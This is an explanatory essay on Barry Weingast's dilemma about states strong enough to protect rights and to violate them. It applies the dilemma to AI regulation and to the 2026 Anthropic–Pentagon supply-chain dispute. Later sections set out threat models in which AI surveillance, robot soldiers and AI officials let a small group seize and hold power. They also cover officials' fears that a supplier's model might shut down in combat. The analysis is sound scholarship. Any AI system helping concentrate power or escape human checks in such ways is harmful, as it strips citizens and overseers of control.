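# Weingast's fundamental political dilemma and the power of AI regulators

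## Weingast's dilemma and what makes a state keep its limits

The fundamental political dilemma is that the strength a government needs to protect its citizens' rights also lets it violate them. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, stated the problem for property in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). A market economy needs a government "strong enough to protect property rights and enforce contracts", but he observed that such a government is also strong enough to "confiscate the wealth of its citizens". Weakening the government does not help, because citizens then lose their property to robbers and defaulting debtors instead.

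The dilemma applies beyond property, including to powers over artificial intelligence, but Weingast developed it with economies leaving communism in mind. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1992), a working paper with the same main title as the later article, compared reform in China and the former Soviet Union, which had broken up months before. It attributed part of China's greater success to Chinese politics. Reformers could free prices and sell state factories, but people would invest little if they expected the state to take the proceeds.

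James Madison had described much the same problem in 1788 in Federalist 51, one of a series of newspaper essays in favour of ratifying the United States Constitution. Madison wrote that the designers of a government "must first enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself". His main remedy was elections, but he doubted that they would be enough, so he also wanted officials with rival ambitions to check one another, and the states and the national government to do the same. Weingast took up the federal part of this remedy and asked why officials would abide by it.

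### Why a written promise is not enough

Suppose a ruler promises to take no more than a tenth of the output of any new mine. The ruler loses nothing by making this promise before anyone digs. But once an investor has dug a mine, the investor cannot move it, and the ruler gains by taking half the output or the whole mine. An investor who foresees this does not dig, so the ruler collects nothing. The ruler would have done better with some way to make itself keep the promise.

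The ruler lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Two merchants can make such promises to each other because a court will make whoever breaks the contract pay. A ruler who commands the police and the army has no such outside enforcer. A constitution may forbid the ruler from seizing property, and a judge may rule against the seizure, but somebody still has to make the ruler obey. Madison also warned, in Federalist 48, against trusting limits that exist only on parchment.

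Weingast therefore looked for self-enforcing limits on power, meaning limits that officials have their own reasons to obey. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (De Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) applies the same test to rights in general, and argues that a right to vote or to own property exists in practice only where officials have an incentive to respect it.

### A game between a ruler and two groups

The 1995 article uses a small game to show where such an incentive could come from. The players are a sovereign, S, and two groups of citizens, A and B. S moves first and can either respect both groups' rights or commit a transgression, an act that violates the rights of one group. A and B then each choose whether to acquiesce or to challenge S, and S loses power only if both challenge.

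Weingast gave each outcome three payoffs, for S, A and B in that order. If S leaves both groups alone and both acquiesce, the result is (1, 4, 4). If S transgresses against A and both acquiesce, the result is (3, 1, 4). S gains two units and A loses three, so one unit of wealth disappears. If both groups challenge the transgression, S loses power and the result is (0, 3, 3). A and B keep their rights, but each loses one unit in the fight.

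A group that challenges alone pays that unit and gets nothing for it. Once S has transgressed against A, the two groups therefore face these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A challenges** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the game lasts a single round, B does not help A, because B gets four by acquiescing and three by challenging, whatever A does. A can work this out and acquiesces too, since challenging alone would reduce its payoff from one to zero. S can predict both choices, so it transgresses. A and B could have brought S down together, and S is safe only because B has no reason to join in.

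If the same players meet round after round, B can have a reason to help A, because B may be the next victim and will then need A. The groups can settle on a rule that each joins the other against any transgression and that a group that stands aside forfeits help later. If S believes that they will follow the rule, S does better to leave both alone and collect one unit a round than to transgress, lose power and get nothing, so the groups never have to challenge S.

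We can use the same payoffs to calculate how patient B must be to help A. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose that if B helps A now, later rulers leave both groups alone and B gets four in every later round. If B stands aside, A never helps B again, and S transgresses against B in every later round, leaving B with one. By helping, B loses one unit today and gains three in each later round, a gain worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today. B helps if this is at least one, so δ must be at least 1/4. If B instead expects S to choose its victim by coin toss each round, the gain from helping falls to 1.5 units a round, and δ must be at least 0.4. If B is certain that S will only ever transgress against A, B will not help, however patient it is.

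So the ruler, S, has good reason to reassure B, or to buy it off with part of what S takes from A. The repeated game has a stable solution in which S exploits A forever and B does nothing, as well as one in which S respects everybody. In *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, Weingast (2007) described a modern way of keeping citizens divided, which he called "tragic brilliance". The party in power withholds money for water, roads and schools from localities that vote for the opposition. Many voters who dislike the government therefore support it anyway, and elections become a way for the government to control them.

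### What a constitution adds

Even citizens who would defend one another need to agree on when to do it. People disagree about what a government may rightfully do, so A may consider a measure confiscation while B considers it an ordinary tax. If B sees no transgression, B will not challenge S, and S can exploit the disagreement.

In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by publicly setting one limit on the ruler. Many limits would work, and each group might have preferred a different one, but once everyone expects everyone else to react when the ruler violates this one, reacting becomes worthwhile. Constitutions play a similar role in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model of federal systems. Repeated play in that model could sustain any division of the gains between the states and the central government, and a constitution let the states settle on a division that favoured them.

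This explains why similar constitutional texts can work in one country and fail in another. The text has force only where citizens expect one another to act on it. The argument also depends heavily on citizens being able to see transgressions. In the 1995 game, A and B know at once what S has done and to whom. A ruler whose transgressions are hard to see, or who can always describe them as something else, has much less to fear from an agreed limit.

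### Market-preserving federalism

Citizens rarely rise up together against a government, and Weingast did not want the protection of property to depend on their doing so every time. Most of his 1995 article is about what he called market-preserving federalism, a division of power that gives rulers fewer chances to overstep their limits. Lower governments regulate the economy, compete with one another and bear their own losses. The arrangement has five conditions.

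1. At least two levels of government share the same territory, each with a defined sphere in which it decides for itself.
2. Institutions make this division of power self-enforcing.
3. The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
4. A common market stops the lower governments from putting up trade barriers against one another.
5. The lower governments face a hard budget constraint: they cannot print money or borrow without limit.

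The conditions depend on one another. When provincial officials seize property or sell monopolies to their friends, they drive firms and workers away, provided the common market lets them leave. The province then collects less tax. That hurts the officials only if nobody covers the shortfall, which is why the budget constraint matters. The national government has given up much of the regulatory authority it would need to do the same damage.

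Weingast later compared countries by asking what goes wrong when a condition on the list is missing. Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s lacked a hard budget constraint. Their state governments spent freely, the federal governments bailed them out, and both countries went through hyperinflation. Mexico's states lacked secure autonomy. Carlos Salinas, president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the country's governors, and a governor whom the president can remove is unlikely to defy him, including on economic policy.

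Some of the incentives can be calculated. Suppose a country pools its tax revenue and divides it among n provinces in fixed shares. If a province pays for better roads itself and they raise an extra unit of revenue, it gets back, on average, 1/n of that unit. With Argentina's 23 provinces, that is about four centavos of each extra peso. American states in the nineteenth century kept nearly all of any extra revenue they raised. Weingast cautioned that nobody had studied these incentives systematically and that one variable was unlikely to account for long-term growth.

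### England, the United States and China

Weingast interpreted English history before 1688 as an example of the game. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked the Whigs, one of the two main political factions, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then attacked the Tories as well. The two factions united and drove him from the throne in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Bill of Rights of the following year listed acts that no monarch could commit again, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent, which gave both factions the same limits to defend. England also had something like federalism in practice. Local magistrates administered much economic regulation and in some places didn't enforce it, so new industries could grow away from the towns where guilds restricted them.

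The early United States fits the five conditions more closely. The Constitution created a common market and forbade the states to issue their own money, and the states did most of the regulating. Weingast attributes the national government's restraint partly to the "balance rule", under which Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states equal. The North and the South each held half the seats in the Senate, so either could block national measures that threatened its interests. The balance lasted until California joined the Union in 1850.

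This rule protected slavery, among other interests. The limit on national power was self-enforcing, and for decades it kept the federal government from acting against slaveholders. In the game, A and B were the free citizens of the North and the South. The people whom Southern law treated as property, nearly four million by 1860, had no move. A self-enforcing limit protects those who can help enforce it, and its durability does not show whether it is just.

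China is the case most directly relevant to reform after communism, and the most awkward. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the period from 1979 to 1993, decentralisation made the reforms politically secure because it created local centres of power that could resist if the central government tried to reverse them. The fiscal incentives also look strong. Jin, Qian and Weingast calculated that Chinese provinces kept on average 89 percent of each additional unit of revenue between 1981 and 1992. But China had no independent courts or competitive elections to hold the central government to the arrangement. Weingast conceded in 2007 that China might fail the condition of secure autonomy, and that some internal trade barriers remained.

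### The two dilemmas of federalism

De Figueiredo and Weingast set out two dilemmas that federal systems face. The first is how to stop the national government from overwhelming the states, and the second is how to stop the states from undermining the union by leaving others to pay for common goods such as defence. Solving one tends to worsen the other, since a national government with enough power to police the states has more power to exploit them.

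Their model begins with n states and no centre. In each round every state either contributes one unit to a common good or shirks. Each unit contributed yields θ units of benefit, which all the states share equally. If θ is more than one but less than n, the states do best when all of them contribute, yet each gets back less than it puts in and would rather leave the job to the others. The states can threaten never to contribute again once anybody shirks. With δ as before, and δθ below one, that threat sustains cooperation only in groups no larger than

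n* = θ(1 − δ) / (1 − δθ).

If θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.6, for example, the largest group that can cooperate has six members. If δ drops to 0.5, the largest has three. Larger unions, or those with less patient members, need a centre that can detect and punish shirking.

De Figueiredo and Weingast then assumed that a centre better able to supply common goods is also harder to leave. An army that protects the states from invaders can also stop them from seceding. The harder it is to leave, the more the centre can extract from the states, and it extracts more from some than from others. States designing a union therefore have to weigh what a stronger centre would produce against the bargaining power they would lose to it. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, the American states had made the centre too weak, and they put up trade barriers against each other.

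### Objections

Weingast is open to the criticism that he sees federalism wherever he sees growth. He wrote that for three centuries the richest nation in the world had almost always been federal, naming the Dutch Republic, England and the United States. The claim depends on counting England, where Parliament could override any local authority. Weingast called England federal in fact if not in law. That is a defensible description of how the country was run, but it is less convincing as evidence for his theory, because so loose a definition could also include many countries that stayed poor.

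Critics have also doubted the incentives. In their 1997 article *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?*, Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman questioned whether politicians in real federations would behave as the theory requires. Nor does competition for residents always push governments towards freer markets. Adler (2013), a legal scholar, pointed out that a state may attract people by adopting a regulation that makes them better off. This weakens the theory's link with markets but does little harm to it as an account of restraint on government.

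Competition between regions may also weaken the part of government that Weingast wanted to keep strong. *State corroding federalism*, by Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman, describes regions that compete for capital by shielding firms from central tax collectors, bankruptcy courts and regulators. In their model, this usually weakens law enforcement and lowers welfare, and they give examples from Russia, China and the United States. This seems a serious objection, because solving the dilemma requires a state that can enforce its laws as well as one that keeps its limits. The 1995 conditions include a common market, which someone has to police, but they do not by themselves guarantee that the centre can keep collecting taxes.

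Cai and Treisman also disputed the Chinese case. In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2011, first printed in 2006), they reviewed the main arguments linking decentralisation to China's growth and found none convincing. They suggested that the successful policies came out of a contest between pro-market and conservative factions in Beijing. Xu, in *The Institutional Foundations of China's Reforms and Development* (2010), gave the regions a larger role, since they ran most of the economy and often started, altered or resisted reforms. But the central government controlled personnel. If this is right, the regions had wide discretion but no secure autonomy, much like Mexico's governors, and China's growth is poor evidence that a self-enforcing limit held Beijing back. Weingast partly accepted this in his 2007 concession.

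The hardest question for the theory is how its conditions arise. *Bailouts, budget constraints, and leviathans* (2003) criticises research that recommends hard budget constraints and a strong central government without explaining how such constraints arise or last. It then uses Weingast's insight to challenge that advice, arguing that a centre strong enough to restrain the regions is probably too strong for anyone to check. Bednar, a political scientist who models federal systems, went further and argued that decentralised decision-making itself makes these systems inherently unstable.

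In the 2007 paper, Weingast called secure autonomy the "glue" of a decentralised system and acknowledged that scholars know too little about what produces it. One mechanism he described is mutual policing, in which the centre watches the states and the states act together against a centre that oversteps. This is the game of S, A and B with state governments in place of citizens. Another, which goes back to the political scientist William Riker, is a party system in which neither national nor local leaders dominate, so each side guards its own powers. Weingast noted that this does not explain why some countries have such parties and others do not.

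## How powers over AI could be turned against the people they protect

Weingast's fundamental political dilemma applies to AI as well as to property, because a government that can stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system can also block a release because it dislikes the company. Suppose a developer has trained a model that would help users attack power grids, and plans to release it anyway. To prevent this, the state must be able to find out what the model can do, forbid the release and enforce the ban. Officials could also use those powers to punish critics, favour allies or take the technology for themselves.

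An AI regulator is any public body with legal power to inspect, approve, restrict or stop the development or use of AI systems. People have proposed several powers for such a body, and the United States government already has some of them.

### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer needs official approval to train or release a model. The main argument for licensing is that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is very large or if anyone can copy the model once it is released.

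A licensing official can do a lot of damage through delay alone. A developer that waits a few months for a license can lose its lead, and a slow review meant as punishment looks much like a careful one. The official could also attach conditions unrelated to safety, such as changes to how a model answers political questions. Established companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

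The federal government has no general power to license AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. The order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that it expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing regime. Developers can offer access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models the scheme covers.

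Voluntary schemes can still put pressure on companies. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework by September, while open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had largely been left out. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders cannot judge whether that is right without knowing what happens to a company that refuses, and they have not seen the framework. Secret rules make misuse harder for citizens to see, though none of this shows that officials have misused the framework.

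### Inspection and access to models

A regulator that relies on a company's own description of its model cannot catch a company that is mistaken or lying. Inspectors therefore need to test models themselves and read internal records. The same access could give officials a company's trade secrets or the names of employees who criticise the government. A spy agency that learns of a software weakness while testing a model might keep it secret for its own use instead of having it fixed.

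Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants in a Commerce Department programme that evaluates models before release. An executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers to report their largest training runs. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

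Agencies can also demand information under laws not written specifically for AI. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Nobody has established any abuse in this investigation, and a consumer agency can reasonably look into safety incidents. But Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so even an investigation that ends without charges can put pressure on a company.

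### Control of computing hardware

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are easier to count and withhold than software, so a government that controls them can prevent a training run without examining the model. It could also deny chips to its critics or supply its allies first. Some proposals would have chips report their location or let officials disable them remotely, which would extend this power to chips that companies have already bought.

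The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it has no general system for rationing chips among American developers. The export rules have already given officials something to bargain with. In August 2025, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales in China in return for export licences. The licences exist to protect national security, but paying the government a share of the revenue does not seem to make the chips any less dangerous in Chinese hands.

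### Procurement and national-security designations

Armed forces need to be able to refuse software that an enemy may have tampered with. At least two American statutes therefore let the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". A company that officials wrongly exclude loses government sales and may also lose private customers that work for the military. In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude.

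### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, describes the restrictions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

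Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court, arguing similarly that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while reserving a veto over lawful operations. This argument seems strong, because voters can hold elected officials responsible for a war but not a software company. But it mainly supports changing suppliers, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do.

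On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because designating the company a supply chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

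Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

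In early rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, but the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a conflict.

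On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the evidence did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials warned in it that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Two days after the date on the memorandum, its author emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

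The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on September 25, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, but the majority read the 2018 law to cover any person who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, the majority answered the point about the missing back door by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals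 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly in combat.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and did not reach a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also objected to the ruling. It argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

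The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A few days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

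Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI acted much like the group that stands aside in Weingast's game, announcing its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But others sided with Anthropic, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists supporting briefs from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, trade associations, former military leaders and 149 former judges. The two courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated at all. In Weingast's account, this kind of disagreement lets a ruler get away with a transgression.

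This case supports only limited conclusions about AI safety regulation. Hegseth used a power over military purchasing to try to remove a developer's restrictions, not to stop a dangerous model. An AI regulator would work under a different law, perhaps with more independence from the president. One dispute is also weak evidence of how often officials would abuse such a body, and this one is still in court. But an AI safety law would be similarly difficult to write. In 2010, Congress passed the statute at issue in Lin's case out of concern about attacks through global supply chains, and the Pentagon applied it to an American company after a contract negotiation failed. A licensing law would also have to define "risk", and a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers would give officials similar discretion.

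### The danger of a weak state

A state can also have too little power over AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful to release publicly. Over the next two months, the model found 6,202 high- or critical-severity software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal. Anthropic decided by itself to hold the model back, and a competitor with a similar model would not have needed a federal licence to release it.

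The economist Daron Acemoglu modelled both dangers in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (2005). A selfish ruler taxes citizens and can spend some of the money on public goods, such as roads, that make the citizens' later work more productive. Citizens can hide their output from the tax collector, but they lose part of it when they do. The state is stronger when hiding loses them more, because the ruler can then take more before they start hiding. A weak ruler will collect little in any case and so has no reason to build roads. If the ruler is very strong, citizens expect to lose most of what they produce, so they invest little.

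We can see the trade-off in a simple version of the model. Let h be the largest share of output that the ruler can take before citizens hide it. With convenient assumptions about costs, the ruler provides public goods in proportion to h(1 − h), and citizens produce in proportion to (1 − h) for each unit of public goods. Total output is then proportional to

h(1 − h)².

This is zero when h is 0 or 1 and highest when h is one third. The ruler's own income is highest when h is one half, so the ruler wants a stronger state than is best for the economy.

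Acemoglu found a similar pattern for political strength, or how hard the ruler is to remove. A ruler who expects to lose office soon gains little from public goods whose benefits come later. But Acemoglu also described a "consensually strong" state, in which citizens accept high taxes because they can easily replace a ruler who fails to spend the money on public goods. Such a state does better than the simple trade-off suggests, because its ruler has both a large budget and a reason to spend it well.

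This applies to AI only by analogy, but it suggests why a regulator without authority might stay incompetent. An agency that cannot act on its test results has little reason to become good at testing. The model also leaves out disasters. If a single release could kill very large numbers of people, the harm from a weak state could be far worse than some lost output, and it might be worth accepting a greater risk of abuse to avoid that harm.

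### Whether to create the power

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, would not create a power to license AI models. Without that power, officials could not use licences to punish a critic. The Anthropic dispute shows a limit of this approach, because officials did the damage with procurement powers they already had, and those will remain whether or not Congress creates an AI regulator. But the dispute also supports the approach, because a licensing power could have let the same officials stop Anthropic from selling to anyone.

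Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and later joined a brief supporting Anthropic, would not create it yet. If legislators wait, they will know more about the risks and can write a narrower law. But they may write it in the weeks after a disaster, when few of them will want to argue for limits on the government.

*We Need an AI Regulator*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, argues that governments should start now, as do Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. A government cannot hire experts and develop reliable tests quickly, so one that waits for clear evidence of danger may be unable to respond when the danger comes. Weingast's dilemma applies less to this preparation, because officials can do less harm with experts and tests than with a power to forbid. But experts and tests cannot stop a developer who ignores them.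 To do that, the state needs the power that worries Ball and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, would create power over AI only in forms that do not concentrate it. In *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024), he argued that people worried about AI tend to favour strategies that increase their own influence, and that this provokes resistance from everyone else. His position takes the dilemma more seriously than a plan that assumes the regulator will be well-meaning. But it may make it harder to act quickly. If several bodies must agree before anyone can stop a release, a developer can avoid being stopped by winning over just one of them, or by publishing the model while they are still deciding.

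## How control of advanced AI could weaken the checks on a state

An official who can refuse a licence has power over AI companies but still needs police officers to enforce orders and workers to pay the taxes that fund the police. A state that commands advanced AI, by owning the systems or directing what they do, might need far fewer people to run a country. A government can regulate AI without commanding it, just as it regulates banks without owning them. Dean Ball, who wants AI to stay in private hands under light regulation, made a similar comparison in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He thinks people would have little liberty in practice if the government owned every bank and could see and control all spending.

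Regulation of AI companies could gradually turn into state control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how this might happen in the United States. In this scenario, the government tries to stay ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data. It then pays for some of their research, favours the companies most likely to build the best models, and helps guard those models against theft. Eventually the companies and the state become impossible to tell apart. Carvalho treats this as part of a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome.

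### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

In Weingast's game, the ruler stays in power as long as one of the two groups of citizens acquiesces. In a real country, acquiescing largely means turning up for work. Soldiers obey orders, officials process paperwork, and everyone else earns the money that the state taxes. AI could make a ruler less dependent on all of these people.

Soldiers may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd. The political scientist Rory Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. Amodei thinks AI would remove this limit. Autonomous weapons would carry out an order to fire unless somebody had designed them not to.

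Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI on society, made a broader version of the argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. With enough AI workers, a small group could do these things without them.

Officials can obstruct a ruler too, by leaking, delaying or resigning. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect governments to hand most administrative work to AI once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. Governments would do this because the AI would be cheaper and often better. Several AI agents could share a policy analyst's job, with one reviewing regulations and another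 checking case law, while a human administrator approved or rejected the result. A ruler would then have to win over only the administrators. The three also doubt whether AI agents would reliably share the commitments that human officials bring to their work.

The argument about taxpayers is partly historical. According to Carvalho, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes. They also supported public schools and health care because they needed capable workers. If AI and robots did the work, elites would no longer have either reason. Hadshar compared the result to oil-rich autocracies, whose governments live on oil revenue and so can neglect their citizens.

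This comparison assumes that the state can collect revenue from AI, and Carvalho gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose a family that owns a car factory switches to making robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything, so the state has little to tax. The family would no longer depend on workers, but the government might be poorer. A ruler becomes independent of the public only by owning the AI or being able to tax those who do.

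### Surveillance under unchanged laws

Before citizens can act together to remove a ruler, they have to learn that others are willing to act. Surveillance can help a ruler find the organisers before they have gathered much support, and AI could make surveillance much cheaper without any change in the law.

Ball explained to Mounk how this could happen in the United States. The government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often buy data about the same person from a commercial vendor. Analysing that data does not count as surveillance under the relevant national-security laws. Most people had little to fear from this gap, because paying an analyst to track one family would have cost far more than the information was worth. With millions of AI agents, the government could track that family for almost nothing, and the law would no longer protect people from mass surveillance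 even though it had not changed.

In Weingast's account of constitutions, citizens know when to act because the ruler has crossed an agreed line. Officials who analyse purchased data have not crossed one, which is a problem for this account. Some citizens may feel that the state has wronged them, but others can truthfully reply that it has followed the rules.

Some evidence suggests that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. They also found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

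### Changing one rule of the game

We can add a ruler who no longer needs supporters to Weingast's game by changing one rule, so that A and B cannot remove S even if both challenge. This version is only an illustration, not a published result. Once S has transgressed against A, the groups face these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
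| **A challenges** | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |

Only the bottom-right cell has changed, from 3, 3. Each group now loses one unit by challenging, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game no longer gives B a reason to help A, however much B cares about the future, because A can no longer protect B later. S gets three units a round by transgressing and one by leaving both groups alone, so it transgresses every time. S also has no reason to keep B content, and can transgress against B whenever it likes.

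This result depends on a challenge being hopeless. Suppose instead that a joint challenge succeeds with probability p, and that A and B mount one whenever S transgresses. Let δ, which earlier measured B's patience, now measure S's. Leaving both groups alone is worth 1/(1 − δ) to S. If S transgresses once, it survives with probability 1 − p, in which case it gets three units now and one in each later round. S therefore does at least as well by leaving them alone if

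(1 − p)(3 − 2δ) ≤ 1.

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a one-in-six chance of losing power is enough to deter the ruler, S, but the chance has to be at least one half if δ is 0.5. A patient ruler has a lot to lose, so AI would have to make that ruler very secure before citizens lost all their leverage.

A challenge that is certain to fail can still deter S if S would lose enough from it. If S lost more than two units in a general strike, it would end up with less than the one unit it gets by respecting both groups. To be free of public constraint, a ruler would therefore need robot workers to make a strike harmless as well as robot soldiers to put down an uprising.

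### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues describe a more gradual change, using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society. A country stays free only while the state and organised citizens keep each other in balance.

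Bullock and colleagues write that the institutions of free societies are "not necessarily self-enforcing" and depend partly on technology. They cite researchers who argue that factory employment favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. AGI could undo that advantage by giving the state new means of control. It could also push a country out of the corridor on the other side, where the state is too weak, if private groups gained abilities that the state could not match, so keeping AI away from the government would not necessarily keep people free.

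### Courts and legislatures

Citizens rarely have to remove a ruler whom courts and legislatures can restrain. Hadshar told Qureshi that these checks evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" and may not carry over to AI. Courts can take months to rule. Anthropic waited more than five months for a judgment in one of its two lawsuits against the Pentagon, and the other was still open after eight. A government with millions of AI workers could do a great deal in that time.

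Hadshar gives several reasons why the public might not resist a handful of people taking control, even though almost everyone would lose. People could mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption, or be too busy with a war or mass unemployment to respond. Those best placed to resist might be getting rich. In a country like the United States, which Hadshar does not expect to abolish elections, party insiders might choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and voters without jobs might elect whoever offered the best benefits. A few oligarchs would settle questions such as foreign policy among themselves.

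Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why several checks could fail at once. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses, but they all require legislators who can judge how well the bank is doing. If the bank were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its reasoning, evaluate its answers or tell when to dismiss its leaders. This shared weakness matters because three independent checks that each miss one abuse in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, while three that miss the same abuses would let one in ten through.

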